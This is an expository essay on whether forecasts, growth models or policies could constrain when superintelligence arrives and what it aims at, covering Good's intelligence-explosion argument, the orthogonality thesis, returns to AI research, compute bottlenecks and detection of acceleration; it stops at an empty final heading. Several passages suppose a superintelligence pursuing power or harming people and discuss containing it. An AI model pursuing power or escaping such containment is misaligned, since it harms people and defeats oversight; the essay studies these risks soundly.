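# Can any framework constrain when artificial superintelligence arrives and what it does?

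## What it would mean to constrain a superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. Researchers usually discuss it together with the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over improving AI and make years of progress in months or less. Nobody knows whether or when such an explosion will start, or what the resulting systems would aim at. People have proposed models, proofs, forecasts, treaties and pauses meant to narrow the possibilities or limit the damage, but it is not obvious how any of these could work on something so poorly understood.

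### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", by which he meant a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. His argument fits in a few lines:

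1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, machine intelligence "explodes" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

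Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the fourth step implicit. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) fills it in in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than humans can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans could design. Humans designed the first such machine, so that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it designs.

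There is a gap here, because "better" doesn't specify how much better. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of intelligence, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, halving each time. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but none ever gets more than twenty points above the start. Ord therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for processes that level off as well as for those that explode. Which happens depends on how the gains change from step to step, and working that out requires a growth equation.

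Chalmers also separates Good's idea from a "speed explosion", in which the machines merely run faster, and says either could happen without the other. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

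Chalmers reconstructs Good's argument with three premises. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; if so, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and if so, there will be superintelligence. Each premise includes a rough timeframe and the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

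The conclusion of Good's argument follows only if nothing prevents the intelligence explosion, and this qualification matters more for the question of constraint than the premises do. Someone can accept every step of the argument and still think that a treaty or a pause would stop the explosion. The argument also assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared across systems, an assumption that Chalmers notes and adopts for simplicity.

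More recent versions of the argument start with less capable AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues base their argument on AI systems that do a growing share of AI research and development, so that each generation enlarges the workforce that builds the next, rather than on a single machine that outclasses everybody at everything. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

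### Where the bar sits

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its pace, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had defined it by its outcome, as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. A burst that squeezes five years of progress into five months and then stalls meets the first definition but may not meet the second. The pace definition is more useful for most purposes because it describes something people could in principle measure while it happens, although Chan and colleagues concede that a precise test for it is "tricky" and still needs work.

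The threshold for superintelligence varies even more. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses organisations as the comparison. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem, and no system could pass the test. A program that beats everyone at only one thing, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo, does not count.

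So a system could meet Good's definition and still fall far short of the definition used at DeepMind. The difference matters because a security team might be able to contain a system that is smarter than any of its members, but not one that can outwork an entire research field.

### Timing and direction, prediction and practice

In his paper, Good called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't refute his argument, because none of its steps depends on a date.

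He also attached a condition to his most famous line. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes the condition in his essay *Technological Singularity*, but Chalmers and Ord quote the passage without it. Even with a correct forecast of the date, Good would not have known whether the machine would be docile.

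The timing and direction of superintelligence are separate unknowns. Timing covers when an intelligence explosion starts and how fast it runs, while direction covers what a superintelligence aims at and which outcomes it brings about. Timing is hard to constrain because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, AI speeds up research while each further advance takes more effort, and both effects can grow exponentially. The long-run result depends on the difference between the two growth rates. Nobody can measure that difference reliably in the early phase, and a small error in it compounds. Direction is hard to constrain for a different reason, which concerns how intelligence relates to goals.

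A constraint can also be predictive or practical. A predictive constraint is a reason to rule out some dates or behaviours, or to consider them less likely, and it changes nothing in the world. A practical constraint is a design, rule or agreement that changes what people build, when they build it, or what it can do. Either kind can apply to timing or direction, which gives four combinations.

| Constraint | Everyday example | Counterpart in AI |
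|---|---|---|
| Predictive, on timing | Forecasters can give the hour at which a storm will reach the coast, and cannot stop it. | A growth model that makes some start dates improbable |
| Predictive, on direction | A hiker can see which valley the meltwater will run down without knowing when the thaw will come. | An inference about what a system would probably seek, whatever its final goal |
| Practical, on timing | A time lock keeps a bank vault shut until nine, whoever is standing outside. | A pause on training |
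| Practical, on direction | A dam restricts where a river can go, although nobody can forecast the river's level. | A test network with no outside connection |

The practical rows are the more surprising ones. A practical constraint on a superintelligence depends much less on knowing the system's goals than on knowing its capabilities. Similarly, someone fitting a time lock doesn't have to know when a robber will come or what he plans to do with the money, but does need some idea of his tools, since a lock that stops a crowbar may not stop a drill. By definition, a superintelligence's capabilities lie beyond anything people have had to contain before.

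### Why intelligence does not fix the goal

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so a system intelligent enough to cure every disease might still be willing to harm people. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point is a possible agent. One of his examples is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

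His argument depends on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Such skill can serve any end. A navigation app, for example, finds the fastest route equally well whether the driver is going to a hospital or to a bank he means to rob.

Bostrom has several replies to the objection that there are moral truths and that whoever fully grasps them will feel moved to act on them. If David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate action without a desire, then moral knowledge will not move an agent that lacks the desire. If Hume was wrong, an agent might still have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains on a future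 Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and planning is what makes a system powerful.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says his thesis concerns what is possible, not what is easy to build.

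That last point bears on an objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which calls stories about a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. The paper argues that the two developed together in living things. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values already in it. This may well be true of organisms, and it is a fair reason to doubt that a superintelligence would have a goal picked at random from Bostrom's graph. But the values that evolution builds into an organism serve that organism. If the process that produces a superintelligence builds values into it in the same way, those values will suit that process and need not include any concern for people.

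The orthogonality thesis implies that a system's intelligence alone does not guarantee what goals it will have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that training a very capable system does not ensure that it has any particular final goal, including human welfare.

Bostrom suggests three ways we might predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers can reliably engineer its goals, their intentions are a good guide to its behaviour. If engineers make it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives, though copying and later enhancement could corrupt them. And if agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals (instrumental convergence), an observer can predict part of its behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goal.

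An intelligence explosion would challenge the first route most, because humans would no longer design the machines. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### What to ask of a framework

There are three main views on whether a general framework can help predict or constrain a superintelligence when its arrival date and goals are both unknown. Vinge comes closest to the view that no framework can work, at least for prediction, because he holds that humans cannot express the thoughts of a greater-than-human intellect. Chan and colleagues think partial frameworks can work. They recommend reporting rules, limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period, and isolated test environments, though they admit they do not know whether an explosion will happen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor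 are closest to the view that the scenario is too unlikely to need a framework. According to Genewein and colleagues' summary, they see AI as a "normal technology" that will have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and develop at a pace to which societies can adapt.

Choosing between these answers in general is difficult. It is easier to take one proposed constraint at a time and ask what it constrains, on which assumptions, and how tightly.

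Chalmers's version of Good's argument, for example, is a predictive constraint on timing. It assumes his three premises, a notion of intelligence that allows comparison between systems, and the absence of defeaters. Chalmers reads "before long" as "within centuries" and "soon after" as "within decades". He chose these margins to keep the claim conservative, which makes it easier to defend but too loose to help a government decide whether to act this year or in fifty years.

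## A growth model of self-accelerating AI research

Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, and Chalmers's version allows the process to take decades or centuries. A growth equation can in principle determine both the size of the improvements and how long they take, because it relates the pace of AI progress to the amount of research. Whether it constrains the date in practice depends on how well anyone can measure its parameters.

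### The equation and its threshold

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists have long applied to innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning roughly how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of computing hardware ("compute"). Let E be the amount of research labour. Then

(dA/dt)/A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of software quality, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, every gain in quality slows the next one, since researchers have already made the easy improvements.

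While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, AI systems do all the research, and more efficient software lets more copies run on the same hardware. So E = kA for some constant k, and doubling A doubles the workforce.

That workforce would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 of them on a task that takes a researcher one working day. At that rate, the hardware could do the work of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

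Putting E = kA into the equation gives

(dA/dt)/A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Whether growth accelerates now depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

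To get a date, call the growth rate at the moment of full automation g, and measure A in units that make it 1 at that moment. The equation becomes dA/dt = g · A^(1+λ−β), and integrating it gives

A(t) = [1 − (λ−β) · g · t]^(−1/(λ−β))

When λ is larger than β, the bracket shrinks to zero at

t* = 1/((λ−β) · g)

and A becomes infinite.

Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model breaks down, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ho and Whitfill of the research organisation Epoch AI argue similarly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Economists built the equation for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year, but here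 it is applied to growth of several hundred percent. And r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. So t* is best read as a date by which factors outside the equation must have begun to limit growth, and only the speed-up before that date might be a forecast.

To illustrate how sensitive the date is, suppose g is 1.1 a year, so software quality roughly triples in the first year, and only the difference between the exponents varies.

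| λ − β | Years until progress is ten times as fast | Years until the model gives infinity (t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 18 |
| −0.05 | never (the pace halves after 18 years) | never |

Going from 0.2 to 0.05 moves the date by more than thirteen years. The last two rows are a bigger problem for forecasters because only one leads to an explosion, yet they look almost the same early on. After one year, the growth rate has risen by about 6% in one case and fallen by about 5% in the other. Present estimates of software progress are far too rough to distinguish the two.

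### What the estimates of r rest on

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research output using earlier estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. If this year's algorithms need a third of last year's compute, software quality has tripled. They measured research input by counting the papers published in each field. Because they had only an average growth rate of software quality for each field, rather than yearly measurements, they used Bayesian inference, starting from weak prior assumptions and updating on the trend.

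The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

To turn these numbers into a timetable, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates of the two exponents across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months to match the recent pace of gains in training efficiency. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

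If the same sum continues forever, it comes to about 19 months. So the model goes from a tenfold speed-up to infinite progress in under two months, which is a reason not to rely on its results beyond the tenfold speed-up.

The result holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. The 17 months also start at full automation, and the model cannot predict when that will happen.

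The value λ = 1.40 is also a problem. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, when duplicated effort should make the pace less than double. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to limited data, though they hope that the ratio of the exponents is still about right. But the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates, while the timetable depends on the difference between the exponents. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The change is modest, but it comes from varying only λ, which the data barely constrain, while holding the better-measured r fixed.

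Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 instead of by paper counts. If software progress has been steady, r equals the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the inputs. They put the growth rate of software efficiency at 1.1 a year, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, and gave compute about two thirds of the weight. So r is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96, which is just below the threshold.

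Neither measure of input is good. A count of language papers misses work such as the computer vision research that inspired residual connections, which language models rely on. The OpenAI figures leave out academic research that the company builds on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate, perhaps back above 1.

Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true r could be higher or lower than these estimates. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on having more compute. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains at large scale but relatively small ones at small scale. If compute were fixed, r would therefore be lower than the historical figure. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and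 including them would raise r.

The estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of automated researchers depends on how much compute it takes to run a model, but the data cover how much it takes to train one. More efficient training produces better systems rather than more of them. Keeping E = kA therefore requires assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, which Chan and colleagues themselves call "potentially questionable".

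### Whether compute is the bottleneck

The equation has no term for the compute used in experiments. But AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a company that suddenly had millions of automated researchers would not have millions of times as much hardware to run their experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) frame the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like drivers and vans at a delivery firm. A tenth driver adds little if the firm has only one van.

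The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. With σ above 1, it is λ > β, as before. With σ equal to 1, compute's share of the research effort does not grow, and the condition tightens to (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is that share. With σ below 1, fixed compute caps the research effort however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused one.

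To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies used much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They analysed the data in two ways. In the first, the input alongside researchers is the amount of research compute, and σ comes out at 2.58, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes. In the second, the input is instead the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, because small experiments may not show what works at full scale. σ then comes out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't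 help without more large experiments.

So the same data support an explosion under one specification and rule it out under the other. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They note that if the first were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed its result, but the result collapsed. This is evidence for the second specification. But they had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The variable they were trying to explain therefore contains the control variable, and the number of large experiments a company can run is constant by construction. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

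The first estimate isn't solid either. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, which is hard to accept for this one.

Ho and Whitfill calculate the middle case, in which σ equals 1. Compute's share is about two thirds, so every estimate of r shrinks to a third of its value. The central estimates from paper counts fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the one from OpenAI's inputs falls to about 0.3. These central estimates are all well below the threshold, and only the very top of the interval for language models exceeds it. The tenfold speed-up in 17 months is based on the uncorrected values.

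Even if compute limits progress, an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it may still be possible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers mild complementarity, with σ at about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about thirtyfold. (If labour and compute start with equal weights, the formula gives a ceiling of 2^5, or 32.) Growth would not run away, but at that pace a year of normal progress would take about twelve days. At σ = 0 there would be no speed-up. Knowing that compute and labour are complements therefore doesn't settle whether an explosion is possible, and the data are far from sufficient to distinguish 0.83 from 0.

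The answer depends largely on whether AI researchers can learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that people already do this in some cases, using regularities in how performance changes with scale. According to Whitfill and Wu, a fixed skill at extrapolation does not help because it raises the number of useful experiments only once, so the skill would have to keep improving. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-size training runs by the same factor. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much innovation each group produces, which would be far more informative than 27 observations of companies that were all growing at once.

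Training data could also become scarce. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 new text will appear on the internet too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems better than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers have dealt with this by letting models generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. Chan and colleagues think AI research suits this method because an agent can make a change and quickly measure the result. Biology suits it much less because results have to be checked in a laboratory.

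### Work that AI cannot yet do

E = kA also assumes that AI does all of the research. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and humans then do the rest at their old speed, the project is only ten times as fast, and improving the AI's part makes it no faster. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still trigger an explosion, but they have no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

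*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds partial automation into the growth model. Tadepalli objects that the usual version lets quantity replace quality, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits software progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the output per unit of compute on those tasks).

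An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone are not enough because the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks without adding any automated researchers. Each has its own version of r, and the smaller one determines whether an explosion occurs.

Tadepalli measures capability using time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He assumes that tasks become rarer with length in a regular way (a Pareto distribution), so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still do.

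Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The second figure means that doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the minimum of 2 needed for acceleration. The 95% intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, so either condition could fail. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability. A good reason not to is that the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which is what Whitfill and Wu's specifications disagree about.

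In Tadepalli's model, most of the uncertainty about whether an explosion can happen comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, none produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Within the model, measuring it more accurately would do more to settle the question than improving the measurements of all the other inputs together.

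AI is already helping to speed up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) studies what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Two of the economists describe the paper, in a note published by METR (2026), as a series of simple models intended to help forecast AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues conclude from the paper that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. A more exact answer would require AI companies to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

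### Steps that take time

Some parts of AI research are slow no matter how many researchers work on them. A large training run, for example, can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after training, or by finding ways to train with less compute, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Ord shows that such delays affect more than the pace. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately contributes to the next, but real improvements come in steps. The process resembles the feedback loop between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where each louder sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time.

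He proves that A can become infinite by a finite date only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the gains must add up to infinity. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the times add up to infinity, so A cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large each gain is. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the times have a finite sum but the gains do not, so A does become infinite by a finite date. Chalmers's speed explosion also meets both conditions.

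Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they hit a floor, growth can be faster than exponential while the loop shortens, then settles at a constant but much higher rate. This rules out the infinity at t*, but it isn't very reassuring. If each trip around the loop doubles A and the shortest possible trip takes a month, A still rises about 4,000-fold a year once trips reach that minimum. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring many of the same dangers.

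Ord's analysis also limits what anyone can learn from measuring r. The growth equation assumes that the effect of A on progress follows a power law, which means any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. Under other assumptions, such growth can stay finite. If dA/dt is proportional to A · log(A), for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential and never becomes infinite. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure stays finite at every date, even though it looks like the start of a run to infinity.

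Measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about the curve's form, because whether one lies ahead depends on the curve's whole future course. Ord still counts a measured value above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and a value below it as some evidence against. He also recommends tracking generation times, which a company can simply record.

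### Benthall's objection

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion before any of these estimates existed. He used a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that recalcitrance might grow with intelligence too, because a system would use up the easy improvements first. If it also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is only linear.

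Recalcitrance corresponds to β in the growth equation. With λ = 1, constant recalcitrance means β = 1. Recalcitrance proportional to intelligence, Benthall's linear case, means β = 2 and so r = 0.5. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from paper counts are more than twice that, but they fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 after correction for compute. Benthall said his was "not a decisive argument", and ten years of data have neither refuted nor confirmed it.

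His second argument, that a system cannot improve its predictions very far by changing its own algorithms, has held up less well. He reasoned that its calculations can't be better than perfect, its speed is limited by its hardware, and it has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without new data. These reasons imply a limit but don't establish how far away it is. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so there was evidently a lot of room for improvement. Benthall also assumed that a system has to get new data from its environment, but models can now produce much of their own training data in mathematics and programming.

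Benthall's remaining constraint is hardware, which is also where Whitfill and Wu's two specifications differ. He inferred that regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more for the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. If compute turns out to be a bottleneck, limits on hardware would slow automated research too, however many AI researchers a company could run.

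## Forecasting the date and detecting the start

The growth equation gives one date for each set of parameters, and nobody knows the parameters well enough to choose a set. A forecaster could instead give a probability for each date, or stop predicting the start and look for signs that it has happened. A government that doesn't know the year can still act on a one-in-seven chance of an explosion within twelve months, or on reliable evidence that one has begun.

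### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their curve makes population proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is that date. The growth equation for AI research produces the same shape when λ − β = 1.

That Friday has now passed, and the world's population is still finite. Its growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since. Another thousand years of records wouldn't have made the forecast accurate, because the mistake was to assume that the pattern in them would continue.

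### Improvements that arrive at random

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) adds chance to the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use. Software quality A rises in jumps instead of smoothly, and each improvement, or "idea", multiplies A by 1 + h when it arrives. The wait for the next idea follows an exponential distribution, so, as with the decay of a radioactive atom, having already waited a long time doesn't make the next idea any more likely to arrive soon. Ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so if λ is larger than β, each idea shortens the average wait for the next.

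The time until A becomes infinite is then a sum of infinitely many random waits:

ζ = e₀/q₀ + e₁/(q₀ρ) + e₂/(q₀ρ²) + …

Here q₀ is the initial arrival rate, ρ = (1 + h)^(λ−β) is the factor by which each idea raises the arrival rate, and the e's are independent random numbers that average 1. As before, infinity marks the point where the model breaks down.

The threshold is still r = 1. If r is above 1, the process reaches infinity with probability 1, and if r is 1 or less, it never does, however large the ideas are. Within the model, chance affects only when an explosion happens.

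Luck can affect the timing a great deal. Suppose every idea doubles A and λ − β = 0.39, as in the central estimates of Chan and colleagues. The average time to infinity is 19 months, equal to the sum of their shrinking doubling times. But the middle 90% of outcomes run from 9.7 to 31.9 months, and 14% fall within the first year. If each idea improves software by only 1%, hundreds of small waits average out and the range narrows to between 15.5 and 17.9 months. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, because researchers haven't measured anything that corresponds to h. Ideas of unequal size would make the date even harder to predict.

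As the date gets closer, the forecast error shrinks in months but stays the same as a percentage of the time left. Each idea speeds up all later ones by the same factor, so the remaining process is always a faster copy of the whole. If each idea is the size of one doubling, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times.

Li and colleagues calculate that, to have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a measure that takes twelve months has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If so, a government that started such a measure on the day of full automation would already be too late to have that chance.

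The infinity disappears if every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the automated researchers, much as Ord's condition on generation times implies, but growth is still extreme. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so software would go from 100 times as good as at the start to 10,000 times as good in about half a year.

### When r is uncertain too

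The results so far assume that the parameters are known exactly. To relax this assumption, Li and colleagues draw r at random from a distribution that matches Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision, roughly 0.7 to 2.1, and leave out the randomness of individual ideas. About 74% of the draws are above 1. Among these, the median time from full automation to infinity is 17.3 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. Across all draws, about 63% reach infinity within five years, 11% reach it later and 26% never do.

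The long waits come from draws in which λ is barely larger than β, since halving the difference doubles the wait. As long as differences close to zero are possible, the probability of waiting longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t. This makes the average wait infinite, even though every draw above the threshold ends in an explosion, so a forecast can give a median date but not a meaningful "expected date".

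Li and colleagues say these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The interval for r leaves out the compute bottleneck, and accounting for it would move most of the draws below 1. The model also assumes that ideas arrive independently given the current state of the software, that no idea makes the software worse, and that λ − β never changes. The last assumption is close to the one that made the population forecast fail.

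### How much data reveals acceleration

Even if nobody can forecast an explosion, someone might recognise one early. Li and colleagues work out how early, for an observer with unrealistic advantages. The observer sees every idea arrive, knows the rate at the start, and has only two possibilities to choose between. Either the rate has stayed constant, or each idea has raised it by a known factor since the beginning. The observer decides once, after n ideas. Li and colleagues calculate how large n must be to keep the chance of error, in either direction, at 5% or less.

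Let ℓ be the amount each idea adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. When ℓ is small, the answer is approximately

n ≈ 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3)

Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law. After k ideas the logarithm of the rate has drifted by kℓ, and the wait for the next idea contributes evidence in proportion to (kℓ)². Adding up n waits gives evidence proportional to ℓ²n³, and the observer can decide once the total reaches a fixed level. If each idea has an eighth of the effect, the observer needs four times as many ideas. But at the same overall pace of progress they arrive eight times as often, so the observer can decide in half the time.

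| Each idea multiplies software quality by | Average months to infinity | 90% range | Ideas needed to detect acceleration | Average months left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in many small steps, an observer detects the start with most of the time still left. If it comes in doublings, the observer needs about 17 months to be sure, and by then progress is already ten times as fast as it was at the start.

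Real observers would do worse in most respects. If they don't know the starting rate, they probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If they don't know how much each idea speeds things up, no fixed number of ideas can guarantee a low error rate, because the acceleration might be arbitrarily slight. A real monitor would also want to check after every idea, which creates extra chances of a false alarm.

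It's also unclear what to count as an idea. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI system, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later over a sign error. The release could count as 719 ideas, 372, or far fewer if only the ones that matter are counted. However, a monitor inside a company could learn things the model leaves out, such as how the company's researchers divide their work with AI.

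### What the forecasts ask

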